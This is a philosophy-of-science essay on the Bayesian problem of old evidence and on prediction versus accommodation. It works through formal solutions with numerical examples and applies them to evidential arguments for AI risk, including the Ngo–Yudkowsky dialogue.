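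The omission can matter a great deal. Suppose, again for illustration, that if relativity is false there is a 95% chance that classical theory is right and a 5% chance that the truth is some theory nobody has thought of. Let the anomaly have a probability of 0.001 on classical theory and 0.2 on the unknown theory. Then

P(E|not-H) = 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011

The likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91, and the physicist who started at odds of 1 to 20 ends at about 4.6 to 1 instead of 50 to 1. Relativity is still well supported, but most of the original ratio came from ignoring theories that nobody had yet proposed.

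van Fraassen dismisses the whole project of specifying alternative probabilities as "hopeless and misguided". That seems too harsh for Mercury, where even the less favourable assumptions leave strong support. It is a more serious worry for hypotheses that are vague on both sides. No exact probability for any one case follows from the "often" in the goal-divergence claim, or from the claim's denial.

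### Sprenger's combined proposal

Sprenger tries to join the counterfactual approach to its main rival, Garber's view that the confirmation comes from discovering that H implies E. Let R be the statement that H implies E. Let P* be the degrees of belief of a scientist who understands the theory well but is an imperfect logician and does not know the full record of observations. She can therefore be uncertain about both E and R. Sprenger assumes three conditions:

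1. P*(E|H and R) = 1
2. P*(E|not-H and R) = P*(E|not-H and not-R) > 0
3. P*(E|H and not-R) < [(1 − P*(R|not-H)) / P*(R|not-H)] × [P*(R|H) / (1 − P*(R|H))]

Condition 1 holds because if H is true and implies E, then E must be true. Sprenger explains condition 2 with the example of a cancelled ski trip. Steven's friends know that he isn't going, and he mentions that if he had gone, he would have bought a new winter jacket. This gives them no reason to change their minds about whether he will buy one. In general, learning what would follow from a false hypothesis should not affect anyone's confidence in E.

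The right-hand side of condition 3 is the odds of R if H is true, divided by the odds of R if H is false. If R is at least as probable when H is true as when H is false, this ratio is at least 1, and the condition holds unless E is certain given H even without the implication. The condition can fail if R is strong evidence against H.

From these conditions Sprenger proves that

P*(H|E and R) > P*(H|E)

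In other words, once the scientist has taken E into account, discovering that H implies E makes her more confident of H. For example, suppose H starts with a probability of 0.2, and R, the claim that H implies E, has a probability of 0.5 whether or not H is true. Suppose also that E has a probability of 0.1 if H is true but does not imply E, and 0.05 if H is false. Learning E then raises the probability of H to about 0.73, and learning R as well raises it to about 0.83. Sprenger proves a similar result for cases where H makes E very probable without guaranteeing it.

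A few lines of algebra show that, given the other two conditions, condition 3 is equivalent to the inequality Sprenger wants to prove. Anyone who doubts that the discovery raised the probability of H therefore has to doubt condition 3 too, and needs separate reasons to accept it in the case at hand.

Pregel objects that Sprenger's theorem does not solve the dynamic problem, which it was meant to solve. Einstein already knew about the anomaly in November 1915, so a solution has to use his real beliefs, P, with P(E) equal to 1, and show that P(H|R) > P(H). Sprenger's inequality uses P*, the beliefs of someone who starts out not knowing E. Pregel argues that once E has a probability below 1, Howson's method can already account for the support E gives H, which is the static problem, and no old-evidence problem remains that requires R.

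One could reply that Einstein's actual beliefs in 1915 were the ones this imaginary scientist would have after learning E. Then P*(H|E) is his P(H), P*(H|E and R) is his P(H|R), and Sprenger's inequality becomes the one Pregel demands. Pregel rejects this reply on the grounds that the old evidence problem then returns for Einstein's actual beliefs. But R can still raise the probability of H when Einstein is certain of E, unless he was also certain of R beforehand, and Sprenger's imperfect logician is not. The reply's weak point is its assumption about Einstein. His beliefs about Mercury and gravitation developed together over years, and they need not match those of an imaginary scientist who learned about the anomaly in a single step.

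### Applying the method to other facts

Anyone weighing a known fact this way has to decide what to remove from her knowledge and what to keep, and estimate how probable the fact would be if the hypothesis were false, before she calculates anything.

For Mercury, she removes the observed excess and any later result from which she could infer it, such as Doolittle's. It is harder to decide what to remove when the fact is closely tied to everyday knowledge, as the facts of human evolution are.

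What she keeps can change the answer completely. In one of Christensen's examples, someone wondering whether deer live in a wood finds droppings, which make him almost certain, and shortly afterwards a shed antler. Intuitively, both are good evidence. If he sets aside only the antler, the droppings still make him almost certain, so the antler adds next to nothing. If he sets aside only the droppings, they add next to nothing to the antler. Skyrms's remedy, which compares all the evidence with all the evidence except E, therefore seems to leave him with no important evidence for a belief that he holds with good reason. If he keeps only his general knowledge about deer, each find counts for a lot.

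Both calculations are legitimate, since one measures what a fact adds to the rest of the evidence and the other measures how strong the fact would be as evidence on its own. Meacham therefore lets the choice of background vary with context. In the case for AI risk, gamed targets and the boat race are both evidence about the proxy claim, so the weight of each depends on whether the background already includes the other.

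The probability of the fact if the hypothesis is false, P(E|not-H), often has the largest effect on the result. When H implies E, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by P(E|not-H), and in the Mercury example the ratios of 1,000 and 2 differed only because that number changed. To estimate that probability, she has to consider every rival explanation of the fact and leave some probability for explanations nobody has thought of yet.

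## Can the discovery that a hypothesis explains a known fact confirm it?

The second family of solutions to the problem of old evidence starts from the calculation Einstein finished in November 1915. He already knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit (E), but not that his theory (H) implied it. If learning this raised his confidence in H, then a rational person can be unsure about a point of logic, which the standard theory forbids.

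### Logical omniscience

A person is logically omniscient if she is certain of every logical truth, including every truth about what implies what. Bayesians require that a person's bets not lose her money in every possible state of the world, a rule Garber calls coherence. This rule seems to force them to require logical omniscience too. If H implies E, it does so in every possible state, so anyone who gives that implication a probability below 1 will accept a bet against it that she cannot win.

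Glymour's conclusion is correct for a logically omniscient physicist. She could never discover that relativity implies Mercury's motion, because she would see it as soon as she wrote the theory down, and her first probability for the theory would already take it into account. Demski remarks in *Problem of Old Evidence* that Bayesians typically deal with the problem by pretending that all the hypotheses are already around. A reasoner who starts with every hypothesis and sees all their consequences can discover only new facts.

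Garber thinks it absurd to demand this of anyone. In his view, not knowing the smallest prime number above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

I. J. Good, the statistician who wrote about the ultraintelligent machine, had already proposed a way to relax the demand. When someone discovers that H implies E, she raises P(E|H) to 1 and adjusts her other beliefs to fit. Garber points out that this fails when E is old evidence, because P(E|H) is then already 1 and she has nothing to adjust.

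### Garber's solution

Garber compares the usual picture of Bayesian reasoning to a scientific robot that can express every hypothesis and every piece of mathematics. He proposes something more like a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements she needs for a particular problem. For Mercury, she enters H, E and the statement R, "H implies E".

The calculator treats R, like H and E, as a single unit with no internal structure. In this problem, a possible state of the world is any combination of true and false for H, E and R. R is false in some of those states, so a bet against R does not always lose, and the scientist can give R a probability of 0.4 and remain coherent. Garber restores part of R's meaning with one constraint, P(E|H and R) = 1, which is also the first of Sprenger's conditions.

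Garber then proves that the discovery can confirm H. Choose any probabilities for H and R, as long as neither is 0 or 1. There are always infinitely many coherent sets of beliefs that have those values, give E a probability of 1, and satisfy

P(H|R) > P(H)

The first column of numbers below is Garber's own example. The second is a variation on it, and E is certain in both.

| | Garber's example | Variation |
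|---|---|---|
| H true, H implies E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H true, H does not imply E | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| H false, H implies E | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| H false, H does not imply E | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| P(H) before the discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| P(H) after the discovery | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In Garber's example, R has a probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and H is true in 0.3 of that 0.4, so discovering R raises the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.75. The person in the second column starts with the same probabilities for H and R, is just as coherent and obeys the same constraint, but for her the discovery lowers the probability of H to 0.25.

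The theorem therefore shows that learning of an implication can confirm a hypothesis, but not that it does so in any actual case. Garber acknowledged that this would require showing that the scientists were unsure of the implication at first, that their degrees of belief were of the favourable kind, and that the discovery itself raised their confidence. He expected the history to support him, but he called this just an intuition.

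### What would make the discovery favourable?

Richard Jeffrey, writing in the same volume as Garber, tried to supply the missing condition. Let R⁻ be the statement that H implies that E is false. As Sprenger sets out the proposal, its main assumption is

P(H|R or R⁻) ≥ P(H)

In words, learning that H settles whether E is true, without learning which way, does not make H less probable. The result Garber wanted follows. Since E is certain, H must be false if it implies that E is false. Learning that R is the true alternative rules out that case, so the probability of H goes up.

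Jeffrey's example was Newton, who was convinced when he formulated his theory of gravitation that it would have implications for the tides, but did not yet know whether they would be correct. Sprenger replies that this gave Newton a good reason to work on the theory, but not a reason to think it true. A theory that makes more predictions has more ways of being wrong. The philosopher John Earman also found a technical fault. If R and R⁻ are equally probable, Jeffrey's condition implies that discovering R at least doubles the probability of H. So the condition cannot hold for any theory whose probability starts above 0.5, and it is hard to see why old evidence should be unable to confirm a theory that was already probable.

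Earman's alternative was to assume that H is more probable if it implies E than if it implies neither E nor not-E. Sprenger objects that this is very close to what the proof was meant to establish. Another option is to assume that the scientist was certain from the start that H implies either E or not-E. (Sprenger credits this to Jeffrey, while Eva and Hartmann credit it to Earman.) Earman thought this assumption too strong. Even when Einstein published his result on Mercury, he had no proof that his solution of the field equations was the only one that fitted the case.

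### A hypothesis and its best rival

In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson changed the approach in two ways. They replaced implication with adequate explanation, which they left undefined, and they brought in a competitor. Their two statements are

- X: H adequately explains E.
- Y: H's best rival adequately explains E.

Kinney (2017) points out in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence* that X must mean that H would explain E if H were true, since otherwise nobody could know X without already knowing H.

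Hartmann and Fitelson take E as known and assume four things:

1. P(H|X and not-Y) > P(H|not-X and not-Y)
2. P(H|X and not-Y) > P(H|not-X and Y)
3. P(H|X and Y) > P(H|not-X and Y)
4. P(H|X and Y) ≥ P(H|not-X and not-Y)

By the first two conditions, H is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither hypothesis does, or if only the rival does. By the third, when the rival explains E, H is better off explaining it too. The fourth says that H is at least as probable when both succeed as when both fail. From these they prove that

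P(H|X) > P(H)

If X is true, either H alone explains E or both hypotheses do. If X is false, either the rival alone explains E or neither does. The conditions make H at least as probable in each of the first two cases as in each of the last two, and only one of these four comparisons can be a tie. So H is more probable on average if X is true than if X is false, and learning X must raise H's probability.

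As an example, let H be the goal-divergence claim and E a long-known fact that people cite in its favour. Suppose a reader has not yet worked out whether H explains E, or whether H's best rival does. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| What explains the fact | Probability of this case | P(H) in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Only H | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Both H and the rival | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.4 |
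| Only the rival | 0.25 | 0.1 |

Her starting probability for H is the average of the last column, 0.375. Then somebody shows her that H explains the fact. Only the first two rows remain, and the probability of H rises to (0.6 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.5. If she then finds that the rival doesn't explain the fact, it rises to 0.6. If she finds that the rival explains it too, the probability of H falls to 0.4, just above where it started.

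Discovering that H explains the fact multiplies the odds of H by about 1.7. Discovering that H alone explains it multiplies them by 2.5, while discovering that H and its rival both explain it multiplies them by only 1.1. So most of the support H gets from explaining the fact depends on whether the rival explains it too, which the reader may never have checked.

Suppose she had heard about the rival first. Learning that it explains the fact would have lowered her probability for H from 0.375 to 0.25, the average of 0.4 and 0.1. Learning afterwards that H also explains the fact would have raised it to 0.4. This rise is bigger than the one from 0.375 to 0.5, although H ends up less probable, because most of it only reverses the drop caused by the rival. So how much more convinced a person feels on hearing an explanation is a poor measure of how much the fact supports the hypothesis once she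 has heard everything.

### Being the only available explanation

Four years later, Hartmann and Benjamin Eva found that the four conditions guarantee that X confirms H, but not that "X is true and the rival fails" does. For instance, let H have a probability of 0.5 if it alone explains the fact, 0.9 if both hypotheses do, and 0.4 in each of the other two cases. These numbers satisfy all four conditions. If the four cases are equally likely, H starts at 0.55, and learning that H alone explains the fact lowers it to 0.5. That makes no sense if Y has its intended meaning. Eva and Hartmann repair the conditions by turning the fourth into an equality, so that H is exactly as probable when both hypotheses explain the fact as when neither does. The reader in the first example already satisfies this, with 0.4 in both rows.

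They then propose a simpler account that needs only one statement:

- A: H is the only available hypothesis that adequately accounts for E.

Eva and Hartmann concentrate on A because, they argue, explaining a fact gives a theory little support if its competitors explain it equally well. If someone proved that every member of a large and varied class of theories explained Mercury's orbit, no single member would gain much support. General relativity gained a great deal because it had no serious competitor. Le Verrier had suggested that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury, and the astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had suggested a ring of matter around the Sun. Eva and Hartmann hold that neither idea was a serious competitor by 1915.

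Nobody has to become certain of A. Confidence in it can grow gradually, as one explanation holds up and others fail. To handle this, Eva and Hartmann use a rule of Jeffrey's for evidence that changes a probability without settling the question. If P is the old set of beliefs and P* the new one, then

P*(H) = P(H|A) × P*(A) + P(H|not-A) × P*(not-A)

It follows that

change in P(H) = [P(H|A) − P(H|not-A)] × change in P(A)

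This has the same form as the earlier formula for how support passes from goal divergence to catastrophe. In the example, A is the first row of the table, so P(A) is 0.25 and P(H|A) is 0.6. P(H|not-A) is 0.3, the average of the other three rows. If the reader's confidence that H is the only available explanation rises from 0.25 to 0.5, her probability for H rises by (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.25 = 0.075, from 0.375 to 0.45.

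The rule also works in reverse. If she later hears of a good alternative and her confidence in A drops to 0.1, her confidence in H drops to 0.33. The known fact and H's explanation of it have not changed, but the fact now supports H less. This seems to describe accurately how scientists treat old evidence, and it gives a reason to look for rivals before counting a fact as support.

The proposal's single assumption is that P(H|A) is greater than P(H|not-A). By the laws of probability, that is equivalent to saying that A confirms H. Eva and Hartmann quote with approval Sprenger's complaint that Earman's condition begs the question, but their own assumption builds in the desired result even more directly. They defend it as hard to deny, which is fair, but it means the theorem adds little to the intuition.

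Second, the finer detail about X and Y sometimes matters in the standard examples, though they say it can be discarded without loss. When the reader learned X in the first example, her confidence in A also rose from 0.25 to 0.5, because only two equally likely rows remained. But her confidence in H rose to 0.5, not 0.45, because learning X also ruled out the worst case for H, the row in which only the rival explains the fact. A rule based only on her confidence in A doesn't account for that.

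A hypothesis can be the only available explanation because nobody has looked for another. Eva and Hartmann connect their account to the no-alternatives argument, in which scientists have tried hard to find another theory with the same merits and failed. If nobody has made such a search, P(A) should be lower, however good the explanation sounds.

### The fact or the calculation?

Howson thinks all these accounts misidentify what confirms the theory. Einstein said that Mercury's motion confirmed his theory, and nearly all physicists since have agreed. On Garber's account they were mistaken, because a truth of logic confirmed it. Howson adds that "H implies E" is really a statement of arithmetic, since Kurt Gödel showed how to code sentences as numbers. A fact about whole numbers would then support a theory of gravitation, which Howson finds bizarre. He grants that the discovery probably caused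 the rise in confidence, but a drug could also cause someone to believe in relativity without being evidence for it.

The comparison with a drug is a little unfair, because the calculation gave Einstein a reason for his belief. But it was a reason only because astronomers had observed the anomaly. If Mercury had moved exactly as Newton's theory predicted, the same calculation would have counted heavily against relativity. Garber's formula makes this dependence easy to miss, because E has a probability of 1 throughout.

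Howson and Garber also address different problems. Garber's approach suits the dynamic problem, because the connection between evolution and AI is new to a reader who has just met the argument from human evolution. In the static problem, the reader already knows the connection, so she needs to answer Howson's question about the fact itself.

Glymour had heard Garber's idea while his own book was still in manuscript. He agreed that discovering a structural connection between evidence and theory is what matters, but concluded that philosophers should study the connections themselves and that the rise in probability was the least interesting part. Garber answered that connections are too easy to find. With suitable extra assumptions, one can link an equation from physics to figures from a sociological survey. So one still needs to know how much a given connection is worth, and Garber thought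 that degrees of belief could help with that. The same caution applies to arguments by analogy from evolution or school targets to AI, because someone determined to find a connection usually will.

### Reasoners who do not see everything at once

Howson reports a more technical objection from Eells, that Garber drops logical omniscience only in part. Suppose H is "p and q" and E is "p". The laws of probability still require a person to be certain of "if H, then E", since it is true whatever p and q are. But Garber lets her doubt that H implies E, although anyone who understood the first statement would see that the second is true. Howson calls this "selective blindness".

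Garber anticipated the difficulty and gave two answers. The first is that a person can be certain that a statement is true without being certain that logic alone makes it true. The second is that anyone who dislikes the mismatch can add a rule that removes it for simple cases like this one. The rule would do little harm, because the implications that interest scientists are much harder to see.

Howson extends the objection to Hartmann and Fitelson. A person's background knowledge presumably includes the standards for a satisfactory explanation. If H meets those standards, that follows from what she already knows, so she should have been certain of X all along.

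These objections show that the formal repairs are awkward, but not that it is irrational to be unsure whether a theory explains a fact. People clearly are unsure of such things, and some philosophers and mathematicians have looked for a better way to describe this uncertainty. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, starts from ordinary failures of memory. Someone may be stumped when asked to name a country with three u's in its name, yet say yes at once when asked whether Uruguay has three u's. Fleisher describes such a person's mind as several compartments, each with its own background knowledge and probabilities, which the person uses for different tasks.

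On this account, a physicist judges relativity within a mental compartment whose background leaves out Mercury's anomaly, though she remains certain of the anomaly elsewhere in her mind. Within the compartment, P(E) is below 1, so E itself can confirm H in the usual way. Fleisher argues that Garber's hand-held calculator was already a compartment of this kind, and that Garber's extra machinery causes unnecessary trouble. Following Earman, Fleisher also notes that physics students nearly always hear that relativity explains Mercury's orbit before they learn the details of the theory. The implication is therefore old evidence for them too, so discovering it cannot be what supports the theory for them.

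Fleisher's proposal deals with both the static and the dynamic problem, but it shares a difficulty with Howson's first solution. A physicist who leaves out E must also leave out some related beliefs, and it is unclear which ones. Fleisher's preferred version accepts that more than one choice may be reasonable.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, takes a more mathematical approach. A program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and revises those probabilities as it keeps calculating. The probabilities must meet a weaker requirement than coherence, which is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by betting against the program while risking only a limited sum. This gives a precise sense in which a reasoner can be unsure about logic and still reason well, but it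 doesn't settle how much a particular explanation should raise the probability of a particular theory.

### Explanations that do not imply the fact

Claims about AI risk rarely imply anything as definite as relativity's figure for Mercury's orbit. The goal-divergence claim could be true even if people cared only about their genetic fitness, so at most it makes it less surprising that they care about other things. Discovering that a claim like this explains a known fact can confirm it only if explanation means something looser than implication, as it does for Hartmann and Fitelson.

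Kinney accepts Garber's solution for the sake of argument but denies that the looser version works. He begins with a patient who has lung cancer. Her doctors wonder whether she smokes, which is H. They know her diagnosis, which is E, and suppose they also know how common lung cancer is among smokers and non-smokers. For illustration, let 30% of people smoke, and let smokers get the disease 15 times as often as others. The probability that the patient smokes is then

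(0.3 × 15) / (0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.87

Now the doctors learn that smoking explains lung cancer. The answer is still 0.87, because the frequencies already contain everything relevant to whether she smokes. In philosophers' terms, the frequencies "screen off" the explanation. Kinney takes this idea from William Roche and Elliott Sober, but other philosophers dispute it.

If the doctors did not already know the frequencies, learning them might well make them more confident. But the frequencies would then be new evidence, so the case would not raise the problem of old evidence.

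Kinney thinks the best case for Hartmann and Fitelson is one with no frequencies. Two materials are stored together in a warehouse for the first and only time, and the warehouse unexpectedly burns down. Chemists later develop a theory according to which the two materials will probably, but not certainly, catch fire when close together. The old fire seems to support the theory. Kinney answers that the first of the four conditions has no justification in this case. There are no other events of this kind, so one can't argue that a true theory of such events is more likely to explain this one. If the chemists rely on what they know about similar materials, they are using frequencies again, and these screen off the explanation as before.

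The condition can be justified without any other fires. Suppose, again with purely illustrative numbers, that before the fire a chemist gives the theory a probability of 0.2 and has not worked out what it predicts. She thinks it equally likely that the theory makes a fire 90% probable or only 10% probable, and she puts the chance of a fire at 10% if the theory is false. After the fire, her probability for the theory should be about 0.56, by Bayes' theorem. If she then works out that the theory made the fire 90% probable, it rises to about 0.69. If she finds that the theory made the fire only 10% probable, it falls back to 0.2. Discovering that the theory made the fire 90% probable therefore confirms it, even though she was already certain of the fire and has no record of similar events.

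This answers Kinney only by using the probabilities the chemist had before the fire. Someone who knew of the fire before she thought of the theory has no such probabilities and must construct them as the counterfactual solution requires. The discovery matters because she learns from it how probable the theory makes the fact. So when a theory explains a fact without implying it, the second family of solutions probably needs the first.

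Different known facts in the case for AI risk resemble different examples of Kinney's. Many institutions have used targets, so one could in principle count how often the targets went wrong, and that count would be direct evidence about the proxy claim. If Kinney is right, an explanation of why targets go wrong would add nothing to what the count shows about institutions.

It could still help someone who wants to know whether the same thing will happen with AI. Kinney himself points out that ordinary probabilities do not distinguish a frequency that merely happens to hold from one that holds for a causal reason. The difference doesn't matter to a doctor guessing whether a patient smokes, but it matters a great deal to a doctor deciding whether to advise her to stop, and to anyone who wants to apply a pattern from schools and hospitals to machines.

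The evolution of human goals is more like the warehouse fire. It has happened once, and we have no record of how often selection for fitness produces intelligent creatures that want something else. Anyone who says that goal divergence explains the human case therefore has to judge the likelihood ratio without data on frequencies.

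## Does a known fact count for less if the hypothesis was built around it?

In the human case, as in the warehouse fire, someone has to judge how probable a known fact was, given a hypothesis. That judgment is easy to bias. An author who starts from the fact and adjusts a hypothesis until it fits will find that the hypothesis makes the fact probable. Many people trust such a fit less than a correct forecast, and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether they should.

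### Timing and use

The argument was at first about when a fact became known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes an older usage in which a theory predicts a fact if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it if somebody had. William Whewell held that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and that scientific thinkers should not make much of them.

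By this definition relativity merely accommodated Mercury's orbit, because astronomers already knew of the anomaly. In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel for a hypothesis if it was not part of the problem that guided the hypothesis's construction. But his example was Einstein, who he said did not use Mercury's motion to construct relativity, and that is a different test. Michael Gardner later pointed out the difference and called the second test use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if people already knew the fact.

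The two tests give different answers about Einstein. He had long hoped to explain the Mercury anomaly, so it was part of his problem. But he seems not to have shaped his equations around it, since he kept working on a preliminary theory that accounted for less than half of it. Not all historians accept this, and *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (Mortera and Thompson, 2025) cites scholars who think he took Mercury into account. Whether he did matters less than it might, because his final equations contain no quantity that he could have adjusted to fit the anomaly.

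### Can a theory gain support from a fact it was built to fit?

Ronald Giere argued that known facts a scientist builds into a hypothesis have no chance of refuting it, so their agreement with it is no evidence for it. Eells similarly held that a fact cannot confirm a theory designed to explain it.

Mayo has a simple counterexample to Giere's argument, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone averages a class's test scores and hypothesizes that the class's mean score is that number. She built the hypothesis from the scores, and her method would have produced a fit whatever the scores were. Yet the hypothesis could hardly have fitted the scores if it were false. Giere showed only that a fit was guaranteed whatever the data were, but his argument requires a fit to be guaranteed whether or not the hypothesis is true.

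Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out a stranger consequence. Suppose a theory has predicted many results, and its author then modifies it to fit one more. On Giere's view, the improved theory has no support, because its author built it to fit all of those results, while the old version keeps the support of the results it predicted.

At the other extreme, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and in his view that reason, not the timing, accounts for the extra confidence. Howson agreed, and compared two equally probable frameworks. The first implies the evidence E, while the second has an adjustable number that its author sets by looking at E. With the number set, both imply E, but the second is now a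 more specific claim and is less probable than the framework it came from. It therefore tends to end up less probable than the first, regardless of when E became known.

Worrall's position lies between these two. He treats a theory as a core idea plus details that the core leaves open. The wave theory of light, for instance, does not fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work it out from the bright and dark fringes that the light makes after passing through two slits. The fringes then support the version of the wave theory with that wavelength, but only if she already has some reason to believe the wave theory, because a different spacing would have given her a different wavelength. If she then uses that wavelength to calculate correctly what the same light will do at a single slit, that result supports the core idea too.

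Astronomers had known since antiquity that the planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. Copernicus's system needed no adjustment to explain this, because it has to happen if the Earth is itself a planet that overtakes others and is overtaken. Ptolemy's system put the Earth at the centre and needed extra circles, chosen for the purpose, to produce the same motion. So the backward motion gave Copernicus's system full support even though it was already known, and gave Ptolemy's only conditional support.

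In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first. On his mature view, it matters whether the theorist needed the fact to arrive at the theory, and her actual use of the fact is only a clue to whether she did. This test is useful for assessing the case for AI risk, because readers can ask whether an author could have reached a hypothesis without the fact even though the author's actual route is usually unclear.

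### Accommodation as a warning sign

Most philosophers who now argue that successful predictions count for more than known facts treat prediction as a sign of some other merit in a theory. In Patrick Maher's example, a coin is tossed 100 times. One man watches the first 99 tosses, which show no apparent order, then recites the results and predicts heads for the last. Another man predicts all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. The second man's prediction for the last toss seems far more trustworthy, although both men have endorsed the same sequence. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10^29, so he very probably has some reliable method.

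Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's example, making the first 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters which man is speaking, because anyone can see the pattern. In Maher's version, the forecaster's success was informative because nobody could see a pattern in the sequence.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, identify overfitting as the specific danger in accommodation. Measurements contain chance errors, and a theory that follows them too closely will describe the errors as well as the thing being measured. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation is defective only when the scientist's methods fail to guard against this. In their example, Penny builds a theory from part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Penny's success gives an outsider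 who cannot inspect the theories a reason to prefer hers, but it makes no difference who predicted what if the two theories are the same or he can score them directly.

The score they have in mind comes from the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model. Suppose a model with two adjustable quantities has a best log probability of −20, and a model with eight has −16. The second fits better, but subtracting k gives it a score of −24 against the first model's −22, so it should predict new data less well.

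Mortera and Thompson use a murder case, adapted from a real one in California, to show how much the order of events can matter and why. The police saw the defendant running from a park where someone had just stabbed a drug dealer, and he had the victim's blood on his clothes. Mortera and Thompson start by assuming that he is equally likely to be the killer or a witness. Four pieces of evidence, including a resident who saw nobody else near the park, raise the probability of guilt to 97%. The defendant then says the killer was a huge Samoan. About 1% of the local population are Pacific Islanders. A DNA profile from the scene matches neither the defendant nor the victim, and it is about 300 times more probable if it came from a Samoan than if it came from someone of another ethnic group.

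The probability of guilt falls to 36% if he named a Samoan without knowing about the DNA report, but stays above 90% if he had read it first. Mortera and Thompson assume that a guilty man would invent a Samoan killer only 5% of the time if he had not seen the report, and would certainly do so if he had. Whether he saw the report first matters because it changes how probable his statement would be if he were guilty. It doesn't change the probability of the blood or the running, so they count the same whenever people learned of them.

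Old evidence also has one advantage. Dellsén points out that nobody can have falsified data to suit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. When Fisher wrote about family size in 1930, for example, he was not trying to support a case for AI risk. An author today can still choose convenient facts and leave out awkward ones.

### The adjustment in numbers

Arguments about AI risk are mostly in prose and have no adjustable quantities to count, so Akaike's formula does not apply to them. But the same correction can be made with ordinary probabilities. The numbers here are illustrative.

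Suppose a general idea has a prior probability of 0.2 and could be worked out in four ways, each equally probable if the idea is true. Each version then has a prior probability of 0.05. After learning E, an author adopts the version that gives E the highest probability, 0.9.

| | Probability before E | Probability of E | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version she adopts | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.136 |
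| Second version | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.091 |
| Third version | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.030 |
| Fourth version | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Idea is false | 0.80 | 0.3 | 0.727 |

If she compares her chosen version with the falsity of the idea, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. But the idea did not give E a probability of 0.9. It allowed four versions, and their average is

P(E | idea) = (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.45

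So the likelihood ratio for the idea is 0.45 / 0.3 = 1.5, and E raises the idea's probability from 0.2 to about 0.27. If she had applied the ratio of 3 to the whole idea, she would have put its probability at 0.43.

Her version does become much more probable, rising from 0.05 to about 0.14, though part of that gain comes from two of the other versions. Howson's point about adjustable numbers is the same correction, applied to the ratio instead of the prior. Someone can use the low prior of the specific version with a ratio of 3, or the higher prior of the idea with a ratio of 1.5. It is a mistake to combine the higher prior with the higher ratio, and also to combine the low prior with the low ratio, which penalises the author twice.

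The calculation depends on how probable each version was without E, not on when anyone learned E. If good independent reasons to expect the first version had given it 85% of the idea's probability and left the others 5% each, the average would be 0.81 and the ratio 2.7. General relativity is close to the extreme case, where one version has all the probability, because the theory had no other versions for Einstein to choose from when he calculated Mercury's orbit.

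When a hypothesis is stated in prose, someone has to estimate the range of versions it could have taken. One way is to ask what its defenders would have said if the fact had turned out differently. If they could have explained the opposite result just as easily, the average probability those versions give the fact is low, however well the final wording fits it.

### Ngo's request for advance predictions

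In 2021 the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky had this argument about AI risk in a series of written dialogues. The theory they discussed was expected utility theory, in which an agent weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are, then acts on the result. Yudkowsky expects any system that becomes good at solving new problems to work roughly like this. His claim is therefore more about what a capable AI system would do with a wrong goal than about whether it would acquire one.

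Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky replied that this "doesn't tend to happen a lot", because people have usually already noticed the consequences of such a theory. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy activities connected with reproduction. A sceptic who is given orgasms as an example objects that this is only common sense. Yudkowsky answered that the sceptic has failed to imagine the alternatives. If evolution had not shaped minds, organisms might just as easily have wanted things associated with rolling down hills.

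Ngo agreed that fitting known data is important evidence, but he worried that people are very prone to overestimate how well a favourite theory fits what they already know. He thought that making predictions which could fail was about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky said he would love a theory that made detailed advance predictions, but that for general intelligence there are "only two major datapoints", natural selection and humans. He thought people could either reason carefully from those two or rely on some other theory without admitting it.

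Yudkowsky and Ngo were partly talking about different halves of the likelihood ratio. The hill-rolling example is about P(E|not-H), and it gives a good reason to think this is small for orgasms. Ngo was asking about P(E|H), and whether Yudkowsky had derived the fact from the theory or read it into the theory afterwards. The derivation for orgasms is so short that it leaves little room for adjustment. Yudkowsky's other examples were that people want some things more than others and think some possibilities more likely than others. Expected utility theory implies both, but so does almost any account of the mind, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Neither example tests the step from people to future machines.

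Yudkowsky also questioned whether the demand suited a theory this simple, and asked whether addition and probability count as deep theories. Ngo said they do, and that both had led to novel predictions. For probability, he cited most uses of the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many independent measurements tend to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that, by that standard, every successful algorithm that uses expected utility should count as a prediction of his theory, and he thought this made the standard too easy to meet. Such predictions would also have little bearing on whether this kind of reasoning appears inside an AI system.

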